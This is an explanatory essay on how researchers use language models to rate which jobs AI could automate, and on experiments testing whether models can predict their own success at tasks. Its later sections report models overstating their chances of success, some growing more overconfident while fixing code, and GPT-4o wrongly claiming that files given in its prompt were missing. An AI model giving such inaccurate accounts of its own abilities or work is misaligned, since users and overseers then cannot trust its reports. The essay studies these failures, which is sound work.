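The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank set up by the former prime minister, published *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* on 9 July 2024, days after Labour returned to power. The paper was aimed at the new British government. It estimated that AI could partly automate more than 40% of public-sector workers' tasks and save a fifth of their time.

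GPT-4 rated 19,281 O*NET tasks in stages. It "struggled with some assessments" when the researchers first tried it on sample tasks without guidance, so they first had it classify each task by features they thought would affect whether AI could do it. They put the results into a new prompt, along with an initial assessment of whether AI was likely to be able to do the task. GPT-4 then named a suitable type of AI tool, estimated the time it would save, and judged whether it would be worth the cost. The ratings covered AI in general, including sensors and advanced robots, but only as the technology stood in 2024.

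The financial forecasts depend on those time estimates. The Institute assumed that savings in short-staffed professions, such as nursing, would reduce unpaid overtime instead of jobs, which lowered the overall saving from a fifth of working time to a sixth. It valued this saving at £41 billion a year, or £37 billion after running costs. A chart title in the full paper describes the net benefits as "only somewhat sensitive" to the cost and speed of the rollout. However, they are very sensitive to GPT-4's answers. If the real time savings were half what GPT-4 estimated and the running costs stayed the same, the £37 billion would fall to about £16.5 billion.

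The Institute left GPT-4 out of its online summary, though it explained the model's role in the paper's method section. PC Gamer's *The Tony Blair Insitute 'did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results'* (2024) reported that several news outlets had covered the findings without mentioning ChatGPT. Other outlets focused on its use. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) called ChatGPT a "dubious source" for Blair's claim that AI could do 40% of public-sector work. The paper made a weaker claim, that AI could *partly* automate 40% of *tasks*.

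Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told 404 Media that the researchers "might as well be shaking" a Magic 8 ball. She argued that prompting GPT-4 in two different ways could not make its answers reliable.

The Institute replied that it "did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results". It said it had developed its rubric on about 200 tasks, comparing GPT-4's output with expert assessments and published studies, before applying it to the rest. It also pointed out that Blair had told the conference there was "no definitive precision" in such figures.

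The reply shows that the Institute did more than put one question to a chatbot. Bender's comparison goes too far, because GPT-4's ratings at least depend on the task, while a Magic 8 ball has the same range of answers for any question. But 200 tasks are only about 1% of the list, and the Institute did not say in its statement how often GPT-4 agreed with the experts. The researchers also used those tasks to refine the rubric, so agreement on them would be weaker evidence than agreement on tasks they had set aside. The Institute also said it had "trained a version of ChatGPT", but it described giving the model a prompt, which does not change the model.

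In *Credible Estimates and Open Science*, a blog post about the episode, Card objected that the Institute had not published enough detail for anyone to repeat the work. Card also thought most of the mockery missed the deeper problem that experts might do no better than the model. One of Card's examples from O*NET is compiling data on drainage and the location of structures for environmental reports. Some kind of AI almost certainly does part of that already, and better tools would change the task as well as speed it up, so it is unclear what it would mean for AI to "do" the task, whether a model or an expert is rating it.

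The Tony Blair Institute's paper defended studies of this type by describing their use of ChatGPT as "a form of the wisdom of the crowd", because the model was trained on text by a huge number of people. Crowds can make good estimates when their members make different mistakes that cancel out. But people writing about AI copy one another, and much of GPT-4's training text about AI was written before GPT-4 existed. Few of those writers had any view on whether AI could do a particular O*NET task.

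### The Senate staff's 97 million jobs

The Senate HELP Committee minority staff cite Eloundou and colleagues as a basis for their method. Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. The Senate staff instead asked GPT-4.1 whether AI of any kind, including automated machines, could automate the task within ten years. The possible ratings were not at all, with a human in the loop, partly, and fully. GPT-4.1 rated 15,638 tasks from 774 occupations, and the staff mention no human raters.

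The staff combined the answers into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as much as supplemental ones. They converted each score into a percentage of employees displaced and multiplied it by the number of people in the occupation in 2023. The total was 97 million displaced jobs. Fast food and counter work would lose 89% of its jobs, accounting 64% and truck driving 47%.

The conversion is the weakest step, and the staff give neither the number of points for each answer nor the formula that turns a score into a percentage of workers. Suppose GPT-4.1 had answered "partly" for all ten tasks in the invented job. If "partly" is worth half a point and the score becomes a percentage directly, the method counts 50,000 of the 100,000 jobs as lost. If it is worth two-thirds of a point, the method counts almost 67,000. In both cases, GPT-4.1 has rated none of the tasks as fully automatable.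 When AI can do part of a task, employers might manage with fewer people, or keep the same people and get more done, but this method turns every partial answer into lost jobs. The report lists 40% of registered nurses' jobs as replaced, and a reader cannot tell how much of that comes from tasks AI could do alone and how much from tasks where it would only help.

The staff stated clearly that "no one knows exactly what will happen", that the analysis "reflects all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT", and that it represents one possible future in which companies push ahead aggressively. But they also predicted, in a table, the loss of 3,310,372 fast food and counter jobs, a more precise figure than those caveats justify.

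Press coverage generally mentioned ChatGPT but left out some of the uncertainty. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* called the study a "ChatGPT-based analysis", but its headline omitted automation, a large part of what the staff had asked about. The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation* also said that staffers had asked ChatGPT, but then stated that more than three million fast food and counter workers "will be replaced". Sanders wrote in an op-ed, which both outlets quoted, that AI and robotics "will allow corporate America to wipe out tens of millions of decent-paying jobs".

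Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast that Bender co-hosts, devoted an episode to the report and called the use of ChatGPT ironic. It is ironic that the staff warn about the power of AI companies and then rely on one company's product for their main number. The irony doesn't make the number wrong, though, and the unexplained conversion is a better reason to doubt it.

### Why the rankings differ

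Indeed and the Senate staff disagree about which jobs are most at risk. The table compares six of the Senate staff's occupations with the closest of the 52 job groups in Hering and Rojas's chart. The group ranked first is the most exposed to deep transformation.

| Senate staff's occupation | Share of jobs replaced in ten years | Closest Indeed group | Indeed's ranking out of 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
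| Fast food and counter workers | 89% | Food preparation and service | 45th |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | Customer service | 10th |
| Accountants and auditors | 64% | Accounting | 3rd |
| Software developers | 54% | Software development | 1st |
| Heavy truck drivers | 47% | Driving | 49th |
| Registered nurses | 40% | Nursing | 51st |

The rankings differ mostly because Indeed and the Senate staff asked different questions. Indeed asked about generative AI, which produces things like text and images, and treated physical work as beyond its reach. If the models rate physical work as essential to a skill, that skill cannot rise above "assisted transformation", where a human still leads, however good AI is at the thinking involved. That rule pushes cooks and drivers towards the bottom of Indeed's ranking. The Senate staff asked GPT-4.1 to consider any machine that might exist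 within ten years, including kitchen robots. Both rankings could be right, because chatbots may put few fast food jobs at risk even if robots put many at risk.

The Senate staff's list exaggerates the contrast because it ranks occupations by the number of jobs lost, which moves large occupations up. Home health aides are tenth at 40%, ahead of accountants, who are sixteenth at 64%.

A prompt can give the model much of the ranking in advance. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted a map of 342 US occupations with AI exposure scores from 0 to 10. Google's Gemini Flash produced the scores, according to *Which Jobs are at Risk From AI?*, a review by the Indian think tank CSEP. Karpathy published the full prompt in *US Job Market Visualizer*. He told the model that if people can do a job entirely from a home office, its exposure is "inherently high (7+)", and he gave examples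 for each part of the scale, such as roofers at 0–1, dental hygienists at 2–3, and software developers, paralegals and graphic designers at 8–9.

*An OpenAI cofounder ‘vibe coded’ an analysis of the U.S. labor market* (Ma, 2026) reported the scores for all five. Gemini Flash gave roofers 1, dental hygienists 2, and the other three 9, all within the ranges in the prompt. But CSEP's review lists accountants at 8, above the 6–7 Karpathy had suggested.

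Ma's Fortune article emphasised that jobs paying over $100,000 had the highest average exposure, 6.7, compared with 3.4 for those paying under $35,000. The home-office rule probably explains much of that gap, since well-paid work is often desk work. Karpathy soon took the map down, saying people had "wildly misinterpreted" a two-hour project. The version now on Karpathy's site describes the scores as "rough LLM estimates, not rigorous predictions".

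CSEP's review found that Gemini Flash's scores agreed well with formal economic studies, including Eloundou and colleagues' work, in rating desk jobs as highly exposed to AI and manual jobs as barely exposed. This agreement is weak evidence of the model's judgement, because Karpathy had already written that pattern into the prompt.

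## Testing the ratings against other models and against measured work

Model raters can agree with each other and still be wrong, just as two thermometers can both read five degrees too high. Their scores therefore need separate tests of reliability and validity. *Reliability* is how closely the scores match when a different model, or the same model on another run, does the rating. *Validity* is whether the scores are right about the work. Most of the research so far is about reliability, because putting the same question to a second model is much easier than finding out whether AI can do 19,000 tasks.

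### How closely models agree

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, found the least agreement. They gave Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 rubric and the same O*NET tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The models' labels matched for only 57% to 73% of tasks. Mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 across models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap could be wider for a single occupation. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* gives the example of economists. GPT-4 rated them 10% exposed in the original study, while GPT-5 rated them just over 50% and Claude rated them 80%.

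Two other studies found much closer agreement. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had three models score how easily a developer could teach AI each task through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a reward for success). In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) had nine models rate 44 general work activities, such as writing long documents, separately for each of 25 groups of British occupations.

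| | Yin and colleagues | Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | Henseke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items rated | O*NET tasks | 17,951 O*NET tasks | 1,100 pairs of an activity and an occupation group |
| Models | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.3 | Five from OpenAI, three from Google, and GLM 5.2 |
| Question | Could a language model halve the time? | Could AI learn this through reinforcement learning? | Could a language model save at least a quarter of the time? |
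| Form of answer | One label | Zero if the task is physical, otherwise eight scores from 1 to 10 | A probability for each of four labels |
| Agreement | Same label for 57% to 73% of tasks | Task correlations of 0.868 to 0.898 | Rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 |
| Lowest and highest mean score | 0.14 and 0.51 | 29.0 and 33.1 out of 100 | 0.29 and 0.46 |

The figures for agreement are not directly comparable, because two raters' labels match only if they draw the line between "exposed" and "not exposed" in the same place, whereas a correlation is not affected by a constant gap between their ratings.

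### The same order, a different headline

Suppose two models score four jobs, and Model B always gives a score 0.25 lower than Model A.

| Invented job | Workers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy editor | 100,000 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Payroll clerk | 200,000 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Laboratory technician | 300,000 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Roofer | 150,000 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| **Workers in jobs above 0.5** | | **600,000 (80%)** | **100,000 (13%)** |

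The correlation between the two sets of scores is exactly 1, but one headline figure is six times the other. Something similar happened with the British data. The nine models mostly agreed on which jobs were more exposed, but the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the model, even though the tasks and prompt were the same. When Henseke and colleagues told a model to look for a time saving of 50% instead of 25%, the share fell from 29% to 4%, though the order of the jobs hardly changed. They used only each job's rank in the rest of their analysis. Ranks alone can't produce a forecast like the Senate staff's 97 million lost jobs, because a total depends on the level of the scores.

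Even people who study these gaps can describe them inconsistently. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* quotes Yin as saying that 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks could be affected, and that 3% to 51% of occupations are "high risk". In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, one of the paper's authors instead gives 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with high direct exposure.

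The difference between ranking and level explains much of the conflict between the studies, but probably not all of it. Yin also told Northwestern University that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other", which is hard to reconcile with correlations of 0.74 and above.

Physical tasks may explain part of the agreement, since models easily agree that a chatbot can't do work such as laying stone. In Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's study, 43.9% of the tasks scored zero for being physical, and the models agreed on which tasks were physical at least 93.6% of the time. These shared zeros raise the correlation between ratings, sometimes by a lot. Across whole occupations, the new index correlated with the 2023 GPT-4 ratings at 0.912, but at only 0.379 when physical tasks were excluded. Without those tasks, its correlation with the 2023 human ratings was slightly negative. Some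 of the drop is legitimate disagreement, because the index and the older ratings measure different things. But the high correlation for all tasks is weak evidence about office work, where forecasters most need help.

The form of the answer also affects the ratings. Henseke and colleagues had one of their models use the 2023 rubric, which requires a single label, and the results agreed with the same model's usual ratings at only 0.57, lower than for any two of the nine models. Single labels are also sensitive to chance. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, found that raising only the temperature, the setting for randomness, from 0 to 1 changed more than 20% of the labels. Some of the mismatch that Yin and colleagues found may therefore be variation between runs of the same model. The published job forecasts mostly use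 single labels, so they are open to the same problem.

Using ranks doesn't remove the problem either. Henseke and colleagues used each model's ranking to study British pay and job adverts. All nine rankings showed pay in more exposed occupations falling slightly relative to other jobs after 2022, a trend that began before ChatGPT. After the researchers accounted for remote work, seven rankings showed a significant increase in new job adverts for more exposed occupations and two showed almost no change, so a researcher who used only one model could have reported either result. In Yin and colleagues' study of US counties, the estimated effect of AI on employment was significantly negative with one model's ratings and slightly positive with another's.

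### What averaging can fix

Researchers usually reduce the error in a single model's ratings by averaging the ratings of several models, since errors that differ between models partly cancel out. In Henseke and colleagues' panel, a single model's ratings had a reliability of 0.75, compared with 0.96 for the nine-model average.

Averaging the models' ratings does not remove an error that all the models share. They learned from overlapping text, including much of the same commentary about which jobs AI threatens. If that commentary is wrong about bookkeeping, nine models may all make the same mistake, and the reliability would still be 0.96. Henseke and colleagues say that their design cannot detect such an error. Their index correlates almost equally with the 2023 human ratings (0.758) and the 2023 GPT-4 ratings (0.753), so it doesn't simply reproduce a quirk of language models. But the human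 raters had presumably heard the same commentary, so they may share the error.

A panel may also be less varied than it looks. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi's *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a follow-up from November, used seven models from six developers, but three of the seven are based on Alibaba's Qwen models.

Methods that don't use language models also give conflicting results. Epoch AI reviewed predictions of automation up to 2023, including surveys of AI researchers, crowdsourced ratings of tasks, and counts of how often the wording of job tasks overlaps with that of patents. It found "remarkably little agreement" between them. Epoch put the measures on a common scale before comparing them, so the differences were in which jobs were more exposed, not in the overall level of exposure. The AI-focused measures did all give managers and professionals higher exposure scores than older measures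 of automation had.

Some of this disagreement arises because the researchers asked different questions. Task scores in the *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) correlate with the 2023 GPT-4 ratings at only 0.54. At the level of occupations, the Atlas's overall exposure score correlates with GPT-4's at just 0.22, but the part covering AI of the same type as language models correlates at 0.78. A low correlation between two indices may therefore arise only because one of them includes robots.

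### Tests of finished work

The obvious way to test the ratings' validity is to have AI do tasks that models have rated and see whether it does better on the high-rated ones. No published study seems to have done this on any scale, but several benchmarks could supply the results.

The ratings could be compared with results from OpenAI's GDPval, which tests models on tasks from 44 occupations. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) explains that OpenAI chose sectors that contribute a lot to GDP, and within them mostly knowledge-work occupations with high total pay. The public set has five tasks for each occupation, or 220 in all. GDPval would be a hard test for model raters, because they couldn't do well just by separating knowledge work from manual work. It would also be a narrow test, because O*NET lists about twenty tasks per occupation and OpenAI did not draw its five at random from that list.

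The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real remote-work tasks from professional settings. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading agents completed 2.5% of the tasks acceptably when the index came out in 2025. That figure is too old to describe current agents. Even in 2025 it did not contradict high exposure scores, because an agent that can't finish a project alone may still halve the time a person spends on it.

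del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-Building Benchmarks*, came closer to what a check on the ratings would need, because they started from O*NET's own task list. They took about 2,000 core tasks from business, management and computing occupations and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet what materials and tools each one required. They kept the 149 tasks that someone could examine remotely using only text and data. Three models then tried to write a practical exam for each task, with an answer key and a program to mark it, and 13 models sat the exams that passed a set of automatic checks.

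The best models had median scores in the high seventies out of 100. Averages by task varied enormously, and in ways that would be hard to predict from the descriptions:

| Task | Occupation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule classes around rooms, equipment and instructors | Training specialists | 100% |
| Assist with annual budget development | Advertising managers | 98.1% |
| Calculate purchase subtotals, taxes and shipping costs | Online merchants | 81.0% |
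| Calculate revenue, sales and expenses | Online merchants | 12.9% |
| Analyse archival data such as birth and death records | Biostatisticians | 6.7% |

A model rater would probably call all five exposed, and it might be right about today's products. The exam-takers had no spreadsheet or calculator, a serious handicap when adding up a merchant's expenses, and a merchant would let them use both. Each task had at most three exams, so a very low average may also reflect a bad exam. The results still depend on model judgement, because language models chose the tasks, wrote the questions and set the marking. On the 13 tasks where all three exam-writers succeeded, OpenAI's o3 averaged 43 on its own exams, while Claude and Gemini averaged 26 and 21 on those same exams. The other two exam-writers showed no such clear advantage on their own exams.

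Nearly half of GPT-4o's exam submissions were invalid. It often explained how to do the exam instead of doing it, or said that it lacked files that were in the prompt. A rater that considers only whether a model can do the calculation would not predict these failures.

The results also went out of date quickly. Models released in 2024 averaged 40.5%, and those released in 2025 averaged 66.5%. Newer work suggests that such exams are worth repeating. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compared scores on synthetic tests for each occupation with GDPval scores for the same occupations and found an average rank correlation of 0.67. Because both measures are test scores, this result supports the use of cheap synthetic tests but provides no evidence about the ratings.

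### Records of use

Researchers have more often compared the ratings with records of what people use AI for. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a measure that matches work-related use of Claude to O*NET tasks. This measure is not fully independent of the ratings. As Mouchel and colleagues explain in their November paper, a task scores above zero only if it has at least 100 recorded uses and GPT-4 rated it 0.5 or more in 2023. A task that GPT-4 labeled unexposed therefore scores zero, however many people use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) makes the same objection to treating this type of hybrid score as independent evidence of adoption.

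Mouchel and colleagues tested how well ratings separate tasks with recorded use from the rest. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen task with recorded use has a higher rating than a randomly chosen task without it. Random ratings would score 0.5 and perfect ratings 1. On 3,391 tasks, GPT-4's 2023 ratings scored 0.766. Part of that score comes from the filter, which removes every case in which people use Claude for something GPT-4 had ruled out.

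Among the tasks that GPT-4 had rated 0.5 or more, the score was 0.543. These tasks were all either E1, where ChatGPT alone would be enough, or E2, where it would need extra software. GPT-4's distinction between the two was therefore almost useless for predicting where people now use Claude. This fits the 2023 finding that GPT-4 and human raters agreed poorly on what ChatGPT could do alone, but the distinction is also out of date, because chatbots now come with many of the tools they lacked then. The average ratings of the seven newer models scored between 0.64 and 0.67 on the same tasks, which is better but still modest.

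Henseke and colleagues have evidence that doesn't depend on that filter. They matched the 630 clusters of Claude conversations in an earlier Anthropic dataset to their 44 work activities. The activities ranked as more exposed also had more conversations, whichever of the nine models did the ranking. They also had a survey in which British workers said whether they used AI software. Between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, estimated use rose from 31% to 47% in the most exposed fifth of jobs, with no real change in the least exposed fifth (9% to 7%).

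So the rankings contain some information about where people use AI. They don't show that AI is good at those tasks, because people can use a tool that saves them little time or does the job badly. Worker surveys are also an imperfect measure of use, as Henseke and colleagues acknowledge, because a worker who has read that AI is transforming accountancy may be quicker to describe accounting software as AI. The models were trained on the same articles, which could make their ratings agree with the workers' answers.

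Conversation records also describe only one company's customers. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) changed only the platform that supplied the usage data, and the estimated relationship between AI exposure and employment changed by a factor of 1.9. Consumer and business data from the same company produced estimates in opposite directions.

None of these records can show whether the overall level of the ratings is right. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* found that exposure predictions exceeded Claude use in every major group of occupations. In their May paper, Mouchel and colleagues took a gap of this kind as a sign that models rating without evidence "hallucinate overly optimistic time-savings". By November they were more careful, writing that it "says little" when an index is higher than observed use, because use of one product is only a lower bound on what AI could help with.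 The November reading is better, because people who don't use Claude for a task may be using ChatGPT or may never have thought of trying AI.

The level of the ratings in the November paper also depends on the prompt. In one version, the seven models saw only the task, the occupation and the rubric. In the other, they also had news and research excerpts, facts about the workplace, and instructions to break the task into steps. These additions lowered their mean rating from 0.465 to 0.311, and the number of US workers in jobs above 0.5 fell from 69 million to 39 million. The additions did not make the ratings better at picking out the tasks with recorded use, so Anthropic's records are no basis for preferring either total.

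### Dated scores and untested tasks

Many researchers still use the 2023 scores despite the later re-ratings. Lund and colleagues, who work at the research arm of the AI company Cohere, criticised the practice in June 2026. They accept that the original work was valuable and that Eloundou and colleagues were open about its limits, but they object that later policy studies have used the scores without repeating those caveats.

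The first limit is the ratings' age. Lund and colleagues calculate that the best models' score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by about 26% since GPT-4. The percentage means little, since the index has no natural zero. Starting from GPT-4 may also understate the change, because the 2023 rubric described an older model.

Re-rating can also lower scores. In Mouchel and colleagues' November index, paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, but court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05. These differences do not measure AI progress, because the team changed the rubric, the raters and the prompt together and weighted the models to fit Claude use.

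The second limit is that O*NET describes American jobs. Researchers in Denmark had to drop occupations with no clean match in the international classification, and researchers in Britain had to assume that jobs with similar titles involve similar work. O*NET also has no separate category for people who label data to train AI systems, many of whom work outside the United States.

Lund and colleagues also doubt that a job is the sum of its listed tasks, because the list omits judgement, trust and the order in which people do things. They point out that the models in Yin and colleagues' study disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work, where a list of tasks leaves out the most. Eloundou and colleagues had themselves written that their analysis would "largely be invalidated" if the task breakdown misrepresented most work.

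There are still reasonable arguments for using the ratings, some of them from the critics' own company. Cohere (2026) explains that exposure scores exist because the direct evidence about AI and jobs is inconclusive, and official statistics take years to show the effects of a new technology. Ratings also cover work that no one has tested. GDPval covers 44 occupations, while O*NET has 923. del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler could examine only about 7% of the tasks they considered, all from office jobs. Someone who wants to compare kindergarten teachers with dental hygienists this year has little other evidence to use. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* takes a similar position but warns that the scores rest on assumptions, including that a chatbot can accurately assess its own capabilities.

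The reply works better for rankings than for totals. It has also weakened, because much of the 7% limit came from forbidding tools, and a test that allowed web browsing and code could cover many more tasks. More importantly, a model's ratings of untested tasks are only as trustworthy as its ratings of tested tasks, and a forecaster could check the latter with a fairly small sample.

Suppose a model rates 12,000 of O*NET's tasks as ones AI can do. A forecaster picks 200 of them at random and has AI attempt them, and it succeeds at 120. That is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 67%, so the estimate falls from 12,000 tasks to about 7,200. A second sample, from the tasks the model rated as beyond AI, would show how many it had wrongly ruled out. Both samples would have to exclude tasks already used to refine the prompt, such as the 200 the Tony Blair Institute used to refine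 its own.

Some of the sampled tasks could not be staged as tests. For those, Mouchel and colleagues suggest fixing the method of analysis in advance and having people who have worked in the relevant occupations label a random sample of the tasks on which raters disagree.

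## Experiments in which models predict their own success

A model's prediction about itself is easier to check than its rating of AI in general, because the model can attempt the task. Researchers ask the model how confident it is that it will succeed, set it the task in a separate conversation, mark the result and compare the mark with its stated confidence. The approach also works for predictions about behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) asks a model whether an edit to a question would change its answer, then compares the prediction with the model's answers to both versions.

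### Overconfidence and discrimination

Suppose a model forecasts its chance of success on four tasks and then attempts them.

| Task | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Success |
| B | 0.7 | Success |
| C | 0.8 | Failure |
| D | 0.6 | Failure |

For n tasks with forecasts p₁ to pₙ and results y₁ to yₙ, where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the formula for overconfidence is:

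overconfidence = (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n − (y₁ + … + yₙ)/n

Here that is 3.0/4 − 2/4 = 0.25, so the model is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

AUROC, the measure of discrimination, compares every success with every failure and counts how often the success had the higher forecast. A tie counts as half:

AUROC = (pairs where the success had the higher forecast + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (successes × failures)

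Pairing each success (A and B) with each failure (C and D) gives four pairs. A's forecast is higher than both C's and D's, and B's is higher than D's but not C's. The success has the higher forecast in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75.

The two measures are independent. If the model lowered every forecast by 0.25, its overconfidence would fall to zero and its AUROC would still be 0.75. If it forecast 0.5 for everything, its overconfidence would also be zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and the forecasts would not help in choosing between tasks. Estimating how many tasks a model can do requires low overconfidence, while predicting which ones it can do requires a high AUROC.

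*Calibration* is a stricter standard than having no overconfidence on average. A model is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it gives an 80% chance of success, about 30% of those it gives a 30% chance, and so on. A model that is far too optimistic about hard tasks and far too pessimistic about easy ones could have no overconfidence on average and still be badly calibrated.

### Early results on quiz questions

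The early results were encouraging. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models of four sizes on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Calibration improved with size, and the largest models were well calibrated.

The models' calibration depended heavily on the format of the prompt. To be well calibrated, they had to see the options before choosing one. Their calibration improved when the prompt included a few sample questions with answers, and got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

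This test used the models' next-token probabilities, not confidence levels that the models stated, and most of the models had not been through post-training. So the result doesn't show that a chatbot that claims to be 90% sure is right 90% of the time. The few models with post-training looked miscalibrated until the team adjusted the models' temperature.

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before seeing any answer to a question, whether they could answer it. A model trained on trivia could partly predict which arithmetic and programming questions it would get right, but its probabilities on those subjects were poorly calibrated.

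A model that predicts its own success well might have learned only which questions are hard for everyone. To check this, researchers compared two models of roughly equal ability trained on different text. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own results than each other's, which suggests they had learned at least a little about themselves.

### Programming problems

Success in programming is easy to check because code either passes its tests or doesn't. In the first of three experiments, Barkan and colleagues showed models 1,140 Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They told each model to give its chance of solving the problem in a single attempt, but not to solve it. They also warned that predicting success and then failing would be "a very costly mistake".

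Despite the warning, every model was overconfident, though most had an AUROC above 0.5. The more capable of Anthropic's Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to discriminate better. Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT models did not show these improvements with capability, though several of them had a higher AUROC than most of the Claude models.

The second experiment, with the nine paid jobs, tested whether experience helps. A model earned $1 if it accepted a job and its code was correct, and lost $1 if the code was wrong. The team drew the jobs from 271 problems that all the models had solved and 193 that none had, adjusting the problems slightly for two models that came out later. They used all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable jobs. On average, a model that accepted every job would break even, and one that predicted its results perfectly would make 50 cents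 per job offered.

A model can earn more in this setting without getting better at discrimination. Suppose the four tasks in the table were jobs and the model accepted any job with a forecast above 0.5. It would accept all four and earn nothing. If it accepted only jobs with a forecast of at least 0.65, it would turn down task D and earn $1, with the same forecasts and AUROC.

Most of the improvement roughly followed the pattern of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which by the fifth job was accepting about half of the work, the ideal share. Its profits rose, but its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. By the ninth job, all the models still estimated their average chance of success at above 50%, although half the problems were too hard for them.

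The models mostly accepted jobs when their stated chance of success was above some threshold and declined them when it was below, which is good evidence that the percentages mean something. The percentages were too high, though the models' decisions were reasonable given them.

The prompt included a hint that accepting a job and failing "indicates that you were overconfident", so it is unclear how much the models would have learned without it. The experiment also excluded the 676 problems that some models solved and others failed. A model could therefore do well by predicting which problems are hard for language models in general, without any information about its own particular strengths.

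In the third experiment, ten models worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs that an agent has to fix by editing the project's code. A technical problem ruled out one of the 500. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. After every call, it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

Most models' estimates didn't improve as the models learned more about each task, though Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail, so their AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting level. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident.

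The team also asked each model for its confidence after it had submitted its work. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure then than after their first tool call, though several Sonnet models recovered some of this ability after losing it earlier. Models that used hidden reasoning did no better than the others. The prompt asked for these estimates and stressed calibration, so they may be more careful than the reports that agents give their users.

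People seem to learn more from doing a task than chatbots do. In research at Carnegie Mellon University, people became less overconfident after finishing, while chatbots "tended, if anything, to get more overconfident", according to Trent Cash, the lead author. But Barkan and colleagues describe the same research as finding that models' predictions were usually at least as accurate as people's.

### Choices instead of percentages

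A model can produce a plausible percentage by imitating how people write about confidence. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) avoids this problem by testing what models do. A model first takes a test that shows which questions are hard for it. It then gets questions that it can either answer or delegate. If it has a usable sense of its own confidence, it should delegate more of the hard ones.

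How well models judge their own knowledge varies by type of question. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, eight of 11 models judged their knowledge better than chance on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers. People would probably find SimpleQA easier to judge, since they often know at once whether they remember a fact. The multiple-choice format may partly explain the models' results, because a model that can see the options only has to recognise the answer.

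### Training models to judge themselves

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, asked two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 model to choose whether to solve each of 722 programming problems or delegate it to a stronger system. Without training for this choice, both models chose to solve all 722, but the smaller solved 56% of them and the larger 68%.

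The researchers scored the decisions with macro F1, which gives equal weight to the problems a model should solve and those it should delegate. The smaller model scored 0.36 out of a possible 1 because it never delegated.

Yang and colleagues then tried to improve the judgement of six small models by training them on maths and science problems. They had each model attempt every problem five times. A maths problem counted as solvable if the model got it right at least once. The science problems were multiple choice and easier to guess, so the model had to get each one right at least three times.

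Researchers compared two kinds of training. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce the correct decision, in some versions with an explanation. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own explanation and decision, and received a reward when the decision was correct.

After supervised training on the bare decisions, the models kept, on average, only about a third of their maths ability and a fifth of their science ability. This made the training decisions wrong, because the models could no longer solve many of the problems they had learned to accept. Reinforcement learning left their abilities intact and usually produced better decisions. It raised Qwen3-4B's score on maths from 0.51 to 0.80. On science, however, Qwen3-14B did slightly better with supervised training that included explanations.

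Some of this judgement carried over to programming, which the maths training had not covered. The smaller Qwen model's score on the 722 programming problems rose from 0.36 to 0.64 after the training. The model still chose to attempt 83% of the problems and solved only 58% in a single attempt, so it was less overconfident than before but far from well calibrated.

To test whether the models had learned about their own abilities or only about which problems are hard, the team compared each model's decisions with its own success rate and with that of OLMoE, an unrelated model. Both rates were based on 32 attempts at every problem. After controlling for OLMoE's success rate, the correlation between a model's decisions and its own success rate was 0.22 to 0.32. After controlling for the model's own rate, the correlation with OLMoE's was only 0.04 to 0.09.

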